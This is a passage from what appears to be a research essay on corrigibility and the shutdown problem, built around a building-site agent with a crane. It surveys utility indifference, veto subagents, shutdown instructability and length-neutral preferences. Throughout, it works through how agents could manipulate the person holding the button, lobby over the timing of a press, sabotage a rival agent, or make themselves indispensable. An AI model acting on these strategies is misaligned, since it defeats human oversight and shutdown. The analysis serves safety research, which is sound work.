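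Undoing can also become excessive. On a scheduling problem with no solution, and with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped.

RAC keeps the log and the recovery program separate from the agent, so in principle the recovery program could cancel the flights while the agent is off. This matters for shutdown because a distrusted agent would not be left in charge of its own clean-up. The separation isn't complete, because in most of the tests RAC used a language model to determine which tool reverses which. RAC also treats a tool with no known reverse as having no side effects. The opposite assumption would be safer for a shutdown objective, since people most need to hear about actions that nobody can reverse.

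Other designs leave the decision to the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a rollback tool for abandoning an approach that isn't working. The agent returns to an earlier state but keeps a lesson about what went wrong, which resembles Arbital's suggestion to keep the logs. But an agent that people have stopped because they distrust its judgement probably shouldn't decide how far to roll back.

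A stop signal can also arrive while an action is under way, so the agent may not know what to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which an agent renews a subscription, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that tries again charges the customer twice. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. In the trials they could otherwise complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply trying again duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials.

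In UndoBench, a recovery method based on the agent's own journal did hardly better than trying again, at 43.9% against 42.8%. In this test, the method had no prepared undo steps and couldn't check with the remote service whether the action had happened. On the three services that recognised and ignored repeated requests, agents that labelled their requests recovered every time. UndoBench tests whether agents finish their tasks, but an agent trying to cancel a payment also needs to find out whether it went through.

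### Other people's later work

Even a perfect record of the earlier state can lead to a bad undo if somebody has used the file or database since. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file and then had a simulated colleague make a further change. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit:

| Colleague's later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
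|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
| Edit to another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edit to the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so it always met the target of returning to an earlier state. Undoing the agent's work also met that target in a database test, where the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the colleague's row. In Git, which tracks versions of code, a command to go back one version removed the colleague's later contribution and kept the agent's.

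These are software versions of the tenant and the neighbour. A merge can protect later work if the changes don't overlap. If they do, the cautious methods leave the decision to a person. A restoration objective would have to treat stopping to ask as a good result, even though restoring the saved copy would bring the world closer to the target.

How much of an agent's work can be undone depends on its tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which change something. They rated 115 of those as irreversible. These include tools that send content to outsiders, because restoring a backup can't make a reader forget a message. The ratings are provisional and may be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 of the draft ratings and moved 67 tools to a less reversible class. Physical changes are rated either irreversible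 or hard to recover, which is the next most severe class.

There is little evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that support for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions is even rarer. Most of the systems it covers keep no record linking a decision to its consequences. If such a system turns out to have acted on false information, it can't identify which actions to reverse.

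## Does the shutdown objective affect what the agent does before the signal?

After a stop signal, an agent can park a machine or run an undo step only if somebody prepared for it beforehand. On the building site, the agent has to do most of that preparation. Whether it prepares and whether it interferes with the stop button both depend on how the shutdown objective (U_S) affects its plans while it is still pursuing its normal objective (U_N).

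### How much a shutdown should be worth

Suppose the agent expects the office to be worth 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and the foreman has a 50% chance of pressing it. The agent could reassure him by blaming yesterday's near miss on a faulty sensor. This takes time, so it lowers the office's value to 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. The agent could also frighten him by swinging a load over his hut, which also lowers the value to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%. Let c be the utility of shutting down after a press.

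| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c |
| Reassure the foreman | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Frighten the foreman | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c |

Reassuring him beats leaving the button alone if 8.1 + 0.1c is more than 5 + 0.5c, so c has to be below 3.1 ÷ 0.4 = 7.75. Frightening him beats leaving the button alone if 0.9 + 0.9c is more than 5 + 0.5c, so c has to be above 4.1 ÷ 0.4 = 10.25. The agent leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25.

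Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that costs the agent something under U_N and makes a press less likely. If c is low enough, the agent takes it. Theorem 2 is the mirror image, for actions that make a press more likely when c is high enough. The two thresholds are

v − pχ/δ and v + pχ/δ.

Here v is the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses (9), χ is the value the agent gives up to take it (1), p is the chance that nobody presses if the agent does nothing special (0.5), and δ is how far the action shifts that chance (0.4). So pχ/δ is 1.25, and subtracting it from v and adding it to v gives 7.75 and 10.25 again. The theorems don't define manipulation, and some honest actions fit the same description. For example, an agent that puts extra work into making its machines stoppable may also reassure the people with the button,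 which makes them less likely to press it.

The safe range for c shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating the foreman. If either trick lowers its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. The range also moves with the office's value. Suppose the designers set c at 10, each trick lowers the agent's utility by 1, and a flood then cuts the office's value to 6. The upper threshold falls to 6.25, so the agent frightens the foreman. If good news instead raises the value to 14, the lower threshold rises to 11.75 and the agent reassures him.

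None of the candidates for U_S has a suitable scale. The suspend objective is worth at most 1 and the minimal-impact objective at most 0, so an agent using either as it stands would try to prevent a press. Designers could add a constant without changing what the agent does after the signal. But for a restoration objective, no constant would stay right for long, because the best score the agent can reach falls with every irreversible change it makes to the site.

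A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows how exactly the rewards before and after the signal must balance. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. It earns 1 for each electric car throughout. In each round, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for delay. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

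The difficulty extends beyond these scoring rules. Thornley later proved three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with the button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, and will give something up to do so.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Armstrong's answer was to let the agent recalculate the payoff as circumstances change, so that the designers don't have to guess it in advance. The technique is called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where a₁ is its first action and

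f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, whatever the scale of U_S. In the foreman example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 with or without a press, and each trick is worth 9.

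After a press, the agent chooses the final action that maximizes U_S, because f is already fixed and adds the same amount to every option (Theorem 3). Before a press, it chooses whichever first action is worth more under U_N given that nobody presses, so it won't choose even a slightly worse action just to change the odds of a press (Theorem 4). It therefore behaves like an agent that pursues U_N and believes nobody will ever press the button (Theorem 5).

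The words "given that nobody presses" leave a loophole. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could first build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the plan with the arm counts as worth 10, and the agent builds it. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button.

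On the building site, this would tend to make U_S take effect just after something had gone wrong, when a clean stop is hardest. Soares and colleagues think the flaw may be fixable by having the agent consider what would happen if something outside its control determined whether the button was pressed, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence about the coin.

Holtman also simulated a version of the 2015 correction. His agent could gamble on making 20 cars or none, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. The agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. With Holtman's own correction, which compares the two objectives from the moment of the press onwards, it refused to gamble when its chance of winning was below 50%. Holtman also found a more basic fault in the 2015 formula, which would make it fail for a scheduled stop. If the agent is certain that a press is coming,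 the formula needs the value of U_N in a case with probability zero, and that value is undefined.

### Why the agent won't pay for a clean stop

Compensation has a drawback that bears directly on U_S. Suppose the agent is writing the software for the five machines and could include a routine that parks them safely after a stop signal. Writing the routine takes time worth 1 unit of U_N. After the signal, the best score the agent can reach under U_S is 0 with the routine and −1,000 without it, because the excavators would keep digging near people.

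| | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parking routine | 10 | −1,000 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 |
| Parking routine | 9 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

The agent leaves the routine out. The correction compensates it for the whole loss under U_S, so a disastrous shutdown does not leave it worse off. In general, the agent takes the action that is better under U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S (Theorem 6).

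After the signal, the same agent follows U_S completely and does whatever it can about the excavators, but by then it may have no way to stop them. Even a U_S that correctly ranks every way of leaving the site wouldn't get the routine written. It also wouldn't get the agent to make its plans abortable, since that too means using resources before the signal, on undo steps it may never need. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but produces an agent that acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

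An agent might write the routine for other reasons. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because their own plans may change. That seems likely, but an excavator the agent can redirect won't necessarily park itself when the agent shuts down.

Even in versions that fix the coin problem, the agent still refuses to prepare for a stop. One forum commenter has claimed, and may well be right, that a variant of utility indifference fully solves the narrow problem of switching objectives. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's instead, and his pay changes to make up for any difference in expected journey time. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason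 to interfere with the button, but the commenter admits that he also won't spend even one extra minute on a route that passes near both places.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to two of their own requirements. The agent should build only subagents that obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise maximise U_N. If "otherwise" means that the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the button is pressed, it can't give up any U_N for the parking routine. They ask how much time and effort the agent should be willing to spend on it, but don't have an answer.

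With no limit on the resources it could use, the agent would go on verifying its machines forever. After the signal, U_S only has to rank the agent's options correctly, at least when their results are certain. To guide the agent before the signal, the designers also have to decide how much office work it should give up for a cleaner stop.

### Putting U_S back into the agent's plans

A comment under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* quotes a formula in which U_S still affects what the agent does before the signal. The agent adds the expected value of U_N if an outside intervention leaves the button unpressed to the expected value of U_S if an outside intervention presses it. Leaving out the parking routine now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and including it scores 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent writes the routine.

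The sum doesn't include the probability of a press. Even if the chance is one in a million, the loss of 1,000 counts in full, and the agent would give up the whole office to avoid it. If the designers had expressed the same loss as 0.5 instead of 1,000, the agent wouldn't write the routine.

Henrik Åslund and Carey start from a similar sum in a forum post. They set the switch problem aside by assuming that the agent can't influence the button, directly or indirectly, and ask what else is needed. They list three requirements. The agent must have a reason to shut down when told to, it must still be able to, and it must otherwise pursue its normal goal. The parking routine falls under the second requirement.

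They object to the sum because U_N may contain mistakes. Suppose a bug makes the office worth 5,000 if the agent skips the routine. Then −1,000 no longer deters it, and if U_N has no upper limit, no fixed weight on U_S is safe against every such bug. They propose instead that the agent first discard every action whose expected score under U_S, given a press, falls below a threshold, then pick the best remaining action under U_N. An upper limit on U_N can also work.

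The paper assumes little more about the shutdown utility function, U_S, than that it assigns one value to shutting down and another to failing to. It does give a reason to keep U_S modest. Preparing to shut down takes limited resources, whereas preparing to produce new goods might take everything the agent has, leaving nothing for its normal work. A restoration objective could have the same problem if the agent had to keep every load of soil recoverable.

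Holtman adds a similar minimum to his car factory simulation. Electric-car production will stop working a few rounds after the press unless the agent prevents this early on by building one car fewer. With the correction alone, the agent doesn't do this, so after the press it makes electric cars for three rounds and then nothing. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any round in which an agent following the shutdown reward could no longer expect to score at least 5, the agent builds one car fewer to keep electric-car production working.

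The penalty also affects subagents. If the agent can build a second petrol line that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it, at the same price, then with only the correction it is indifferent between the two. Adding the penalty makes it build the one that stops. But the penalty gives it no such reason to make an engine workshop stoppable, because the shutdown reward counts only finished petrol cars, not engines. A minimum standard protects only what U_S measures, so if U_S for the building site covered the excavators but not the goods lift, the agent would have no reason to give the lift a parking routine.

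In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth doubts that Holtman's method works. He describes an agent that must build one of two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. He argues that the agent will actively prefer the first because it plans as though it will go on pursuing the normal reward. A defender of Holtman cites Holtman's simulation in reply. They may both be right, because their examples differ. The second production line in the simulation stops only when the main agent signals it to. The agent plans as though it will carry on as normal and never send that signal, so making the line stoppable doesn't reduce the reward it expects. Wentworth's second machine responds directly to the button, without a signal from the agent. He is less confident that his objection applies once the penalty is added.

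Holtman himself found another odd incentive. His correction subtracts the utility a pure shutdown agent would get, so the real agent gains if that hypothetical agent gets less. Given the chance, the real agent builds a device that detects a pure shutdown agent and sabotages its electric cars, then lobbies for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman removes the incentive by redefining the comparison so that such a device can't tell the two agents apart.

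His shutdown reward was easy to write because the factory only had to change products. For real agents, he thinks U_S should make the agent quickly accept an authorised new version of U_N, which can spell out how to stop. He thinks designers shouldn't try to write a complete safe shutdown in advance. On the building site, the new instructions could name the beam and the slab, but someone would have to write them while the beam was in the air, and the agent would need to have kept the crane able to carry them out.

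### Giving the shutdown objective a veto

Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One maximises U_N, assuming that the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, and the other maximises U_S, assuming that somebody will press it. Both must agree on every action, or the agent takes a default action such as doing nothing.

Each part is certain of a different outcome, so each agrees to give the other full control if its own prediction is wrong. After the button is pressed, U_S alone determines what the agent does. Before then, the agent's actions must be at least as good as the default under both objectives, so the shutdown part can veto excavators without parking routines. Neither part has a reason to try to influence the button, because neither believes that anything can. Wentworth and Lorell are less sure of this last claim than of the others, since the agent might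 make bets with outsiders who have more accurate beliefs.

The design places a demand on U_S. The shutdown part has to be able to do better than the default, or it will veto everything and be content. Different versions of U_S would use the veto very differently:

- A minimal-impact objective that starts at the signal scores 0 however the agent has left the site, because cutting the power always matches the baseline. The shutdown part has no reason to object to the excavators.
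- A suspend objective ignores the excavators too, but it gains from guards around the server. The shutdown part might agree to the office in exchange for having the guards built early.
- A restoration objective aimed at the empty plot would veto the foundations.

Even if the shutdown part is rewarded for leaving the site safe, it might veto the first crane, because an empty plot is safer than one with a crane on it. A commenter suggests adding an action whose only effect is to give the shutdown part 1 extra point. In exchange for that point, it might accept plans that lower its score by less than 1 point. The designers would again have to decide how much risk a point represents.

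Another commenter worries about investments that take 1 unit now and return 10 in every later round. If the button could be pressed at any time, the design needs one part for each possible moment, and for the part that covers a press in the next round, the investment is only a loss. Wentworth replies that this depends on U_S, which needn't count those units at all.

The proposal gives the agent no reason to keep the button working or to protect the people who might press it. One critic imagines both parts of the agent agreeing to seal the button in a vault full of sensors, with no humans near it, because each part has bet heavily on the button and expects to be the one that sets it.

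### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi avoids the problem of setting c by putting the payoff for shutdown at the bottom of a ranking. The agent has five objectives, and the weights are far enough apart that the first four always outweigh the last, which contains both the task reward and the utility of being off. In the foreman example, the agent would not lie whatever the value of c, because honesty ranks higher. This works only if the task reward has a known upper limit.

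The first objective rewards the agent for proposing an action and waiting for a person to approve it. Any program the agent starts must inherit all five objectives. That rule would cover a copy of the agent, but it's less clear how it would apply to the controller of a concrete pump.

Nayebi also proves that obeying shutdown commands doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To show that people benefit on balance, he also has to assume that they switch the agent off whenever continuing would be worse, and that switching it off immediately does no harm on average. He calls the second assumption "Caution" and takes it to hold by design, but the designers have yet to achieve this for an agent that is stopped with a beam in the air.

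His guarantee for agents that act over many rounds is narrower than it first looks. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of the objectives, where γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The smallest margin can't be larger than the fourth weight, and the combined weight is more than four times that, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future so steeply would do little to plan a building or prepare for a stop next month.

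Hudson treats shutdown as a goal update in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. His method gives the agent an option to refuse updates without penalty, calculates each action's value assuming the agent refuses, and rewards the action by that amount whether or not the agent does refuse. A small bonus for accepting then makes the agent prefer to accept. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 and unplugging the off-switch first would lower that value by 1. An agent that can refuse without penalty gains nothing by unplugging the switch, so finishing the job without unplugging it scores 10 and unplugging it first scores 9. The agent therefore leaves the switch plugged in and, because of the bonus, accepts the update.

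In Hudson's small gridworld experiment, two tiles on the way to the goal could shut the agent down, one with proper authority and one without. The agent was supposed to disable only the second. Agents trained with his method usually did so, and agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

The method has the same problem with the parking routine as utility indifference. The agent values its actions as if it will refuse every update, so it won't sacrifice anything for a clean stop unless its original goal already rewards one. The designers would then have to put much of the content of U_S into U_N, including a penalty for leaving the site in a state where stopping is dangerous.

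Hudson adds a penalty for creating programs that resist updates, large enough to outweigh any benefit from creating them. He points out that a large penalty also gives the agent a reason to look for loopholes, so the list of forbidden actions has to be nearly complete. Whoever writes the list would have to decide, for example, whether the software on an excavator counts as an agent. Hudson leaves such questions to further research on where one agent ends and another begins.

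## Does shutdown need a utility function of its own?

Hudson's agent has no separate shutdown utility function, and other proposals do without one in different ways. Soares and colleagues say that rational agents have an incentive to resist shutdown by default. If maximising utility creates that incentive, designers could look for an agent that stops for some reason other than a second objective. But the agent will still leave the beam somewhere, so someone or something still has to decide how it should stop.

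### Judging a stop by its result for people

The model in *Human Control* has five variables, in this order:

1. D₁ is the agent's first decision, which can affect what people know and what subagents exist.
2. H is the person's request, where H = 0 means "shut down".
3. D₂ is the agent's decision about whether to obey.
4. S records whether the agent and all its subagents are off, where S = 0 means they are.
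5. U is how good the outcome is for the person, where 0 is neutral.

The 2015 model contained only the agent's utility, whereas here U is the person's utility. Carey and Everitt illustrate the model with a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. The chatbot could steer the conversation so the user never asks it to stop. It could also accept the request and then open a new chat window, so S never becomes 0.

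They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody requests a shutdown, the agent and its subagents are certain to go off. The "do" imposes the request from outside, so the condition also covers requests the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
- **Vigilance:** The agent ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what the person knows, continuing has a lower expected U than shutting down. The person may also request one more often than that.
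- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down. On average, a shutdown leaves people no worse off than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that the expected U of such an agent is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks for a stop and the obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the person does at least as well overall as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected U of at least 0.

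Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would make the half-built office collapse, a vigilant person would have no reason to ask the agent to shut down.

Caution suits the crane better than the suspend objective or the minimal-impact objective, because it counts a smashed floor as being as bad as the owners think it is. But caution is judged only on average. Suppose the crane is empty 90% of the time, when a stop is worth 1, and loaded 10% of the time, when a stop drops the beam and is worth −8. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, so the agent counts as cautious. If the agent is working badly in mid-lift and continuing is worth −2, a vigilant foreman needn't ask for a stop, because stopping is worth −8. The agent is therefore indispensable while the beam is in the air, even though it counts as cautious. Designers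 could require caution in every situation, which would be safer but much harder to achieve.

Carey and Everitt also call an agent non-obstructive if, after a person changes their mind, letting it run is still at least as good for that person as shutting it down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change of mind that preserves the person's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent that correctly decides for itself when to shut down can fail this test. In their example, a chatbot manipulates and disobeys its user but still works out what she wants. If she comes to care only about being obeyed, she would be better off with the chatbot shut down.

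Carey and Everitt propose building a shutdown instructable agent by maximising the task reward subject to the three conditions. This agent needs no U_S, but caution and vigilance both depend on U, the person's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a corrigible agent is supposed to stay safe even when its designers get such things wrong.

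Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the theorem's conditions. AI advisers might debate the merits of a plan so that people know when to object, and attainable utility preservation might help with caution. But that method penalises the crane agent for lowering the beam. The theorem also requires vigilance with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

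They also analyse two methods that do use a U_S, utility indifference and the sum that puts U_S back into the agent's plans. For both, they use a U_S that just subtracts a fixed penalty if the agent or a subagent is still on. It can be this simple because the proofs assume caution, meaning that a stop would do no harm on average. For utility indifference, they assume this whatever policy the agent had followed, but for the sum, only for the policies the agent would choose. On the building site, that assumption covers most of what U_S was supposed to specify.

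Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. They write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user", but they don't define "responsibly".

### Doing what the person at the button wants

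Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, which shares its title with the 2015 paper, describes an agent that needs no special mechanism for stopping. The agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, so when the overseer presses the off-button, it turns off because the overseer wants it to. In one version, the agent predicts how the overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did this?" for each possible action, and takes the action with the best predicted answer.

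The agent still compares numbers, but they rate actions, and it rates them in the same way before and after the stop signal. Suppose it predicts that the foreman would give these ratings out of ten:

| Action after the signal | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Carry on building | 0 |
| Build guards, then switch off | 0 |
| Cut the power at once | 2 |
| Lower the beam, park the machines, then switch off | 9 |

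The agent lowers the beam even though nobody has written a rule about beams or chosen a baseline. It doesn't build guards, no matter how much they would raise its chance of staying off, because the foreman would object to them.

The agent's predictions have to be good enough, and Christiano thinks this is a fairly low bar. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press "off", or that they don't want it to lie to them. Recognising that a plan would mislead somebody is also easier than inventing the plan. Since more capable agents should predict people better, he expects to have plenty of evidence about whether the predictions are good enough well before anyone builds a superintelligent agent.

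This is convincing about whether to stop, but less so about how. If the foreman presses the button because the crane's motor is smoking, he probably wants the power off immediately. If he presses it because the agent keeps ordering the wrong steel, he would rather the agent put the beam down first. The signal is the same in both cases. The foreman may also not know that the brake is worn, so he might approve of cutting the power even though the result would horrify him. The agent would have to tell him about the brake, or predict what he would want if he knew.

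Christiano prefers this design to an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. In that case, a slight difference in values could make the agent and its overseer adversaries. An agent that acts on the overseer's preferences can tolerate some error in its understanding of them, because even a rough understanding would tell it that the overseer wants it to understand them better. It might therefore ask the foreman how he wants cranes stopped before he needs to stop one.

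Christiano says that his argument mostly applies to situations like those in training. If an agent has to learn to accept correction, the learning can fail in unusual cases, such as a stop in mid-lift with a worn brake. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which people look for situations that make the agent fail and train it on those.

Christiano reports that Yudkowsky wants a principle simple enough for people to write down and check, because otherwise an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people and later apply the same principle in an extreme way. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the agent reasons, so the agent wouldn't be consulting a rule that it could later reinterpret. He gives even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

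### Making correction the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) build on a 2024 proposal by Harms. They would give an AI the single overriding goal of keeping its "principal", the person or people in charge, able to understand, guide and correct it. Shutting down on command is part of that goal, so it needs no separate objective. The agent would protect itself only to stay useful to the principal, and a shutdown command overrides that reason.

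One proposed training method would use short stories to show what counts as corrigible. Language models already associate "corrigibility" with ethics and with balancing different people's interests, so the stories use a new word, "anapartistic", and label each agent's behaviour true or false. In one story, an agent is painting the principal's car when the principal tells it to shut down. Stopping at once might spill paint, so the agent starts putting the brushes away while asking whether it should stop immediately or clear up first. The principal lets it clear up, and the story labels the agent's behaviour "true".

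The agent starts clearing up before it gets an answer. Similarly, the crane would start lowering the beam while asking the foreman, who could still tell it to stop at once. In another story, the principal orders an agent to shut itself off. The agent considers giving a warning, but concludes that the principal already understands the consequences and turns off without protest. So the agent has to judge when a question is worth the delay, and an agent that people stopped because of its bad judgement may get this wrong.

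If nobody answers, the agent could follow the example of a story in which an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because the principal can easily reopen it but can't unspoil the food, and then tells the principal. The same reasoning favours lowering the beam, but it doesn't settle what to do with the pump, because the slab will set either way.

Potham and Harms want the agent to ask for advice when a decision is irreversible or ambiguous. In one story the principal is busy for half an hour, and the agent waits because it expects no disaster as long as it stays mostly inactive. The crane agent can't assume that waiting is safe, because the brake may give way while the foreman is running for the gate. It needs a way of stopping that doesn't depend on his reply. Instructions he gave in advance would amount to a written specification of the stop, which deference was supposed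 to make unnecessary.

Even if the foreman answers, he may answer badly. In one uncomfortable story, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that this is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead, but the principal insists and the agent obeys. The label is again "true". By the same reasoning, the crane agent would warn the foreman that the beam might fall on somebody, then cut the power if he insisted. Potham and Harms admit that such agents aren't "perfectly friendly". They want principals to be certified and some harmful actions to be technically limited, whatever the principal commands. To protect the people under the beam, those limits would have to specify the ways of stopping that the agent must refuse.

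The people in charge may also disagree. In another story, one member of a group orders the agent to shut down so that he can change it. The agent alerts the others and asks whether he is sure. When he insists, it shuts down and leaves them to settle the dispute. That seems right for an agent with nothing under way, but on the building site, the manager and the safety officer might disagree about whether to lower the beam before the agent shuts down.

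The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results. It proposes training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing, among other things, whether they comply with shutdown commands in varied contexts.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's 2025 proposal doesn't require the agent to understand what people want from a stop. It aims only to keep the agent from resisting one. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Designers would train the agent to meet two conditions:

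- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines an agent as preferring A to B if it reliably chooses A, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. Making one trajectory better doesn't make the agent prefer it to a trajectory of a different length. This avoids the balancing problem in the foreman example, where c had to stay within a narrow range.

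One of Thornley's examples is an agent that only wants to make paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because its expected payoff is 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 instead of 0 if it shuts down early, and 3 instead of 2 if it shuts down late, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, such an agent never gives up anything to change the probabilities of running for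 different lengths of time. It acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. It can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later.

The proposal barely constrains the state of the site after the stop. A trajectory ends at shutdown, and Thornley allows nearly any preferences between trajectories of the same length. If the building-site agent cares only about progress on the office, it leaves out the parking routine, because writing the routine reduces that progress by 1 unit however long the trajectory is.

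Designers could fix this by making the agent's score depend on how each trajectory ends. Suppose they subtract 20 points if the agent shuts down when the machines have no parking routine. For any trajectory length, the agent then scores 9 with the routine and 10 − 20 = −10 without it, so it writes the routine. Thornley's agent seems to have an advantage over one with utility indifference, because it takes every possible shutdown time into account. But the 20-point penalty serves as a shutdown utility function, and someone still has to decide what else that function should include.

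It also matters when the trajectory ends. Thornley suggests that designers could define shutdown as receiving the stop signal. Then lowering the beam afterwards isn't part of the trajectory, so these preferences give the agent no reason to do it. If shutdown instead means that the power goes off, lowering the beam makes the trajectory two minutes longer. An agent certain of when each option would end the trajectory would have no preference between cutting the power now and lowering the beam first, so it would choose at random. Thornley expects competent agents to assign some probability to every trajectory length, whichever action they take. They would then compare how well each action turns out at each length, which again depends on what their designers have taught them to value.

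An agent that doesn't care when it shuts down may also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft only $3, but the agent steals because theft pays $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley concedes this but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal, since it won't resist. That is reassuring if the agent only handles money, but a reckless agent on a building site would probably give people more reasons to stop it in the middle of dangerous work.

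### Is the restraint worth its cost?

Thorstad argues that proposals like this one make agents less useful. His example is a 2026 experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, Thornley among them, who trained agents in small grids with coins to collect and a button that made the game longer. They measured neutrality about length by

−Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l),

where P(L = l) is the probability that a game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

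The drawback is that a neutral agent ignores how many more coins it could collect in a longer game. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long game two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game yields 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as designers add coins. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to prison, and ignores that not paying makes prison more likely.

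The best reply is that the random choices are mainly a training device. In use, Thornley expects every action to leave some chance of the agent running for each possible length of time, so the agent will have a definite ranking of its actions and won't need to choose at random. It gives up only what it could gain by changing how long it runs, and people want it to give that up when the alternative is resisting an authorised stop. The agent can also take care to avoid accidents. If shutdown means receiving a signal, a robot hit by a car hasn't shut down, so it still has a reason to wait before crossing the road. The agent therefore probably loses less in use than the coin grids suggest. But the theft example shows that it still loses something, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist without such training, which is Thorstad's main question.

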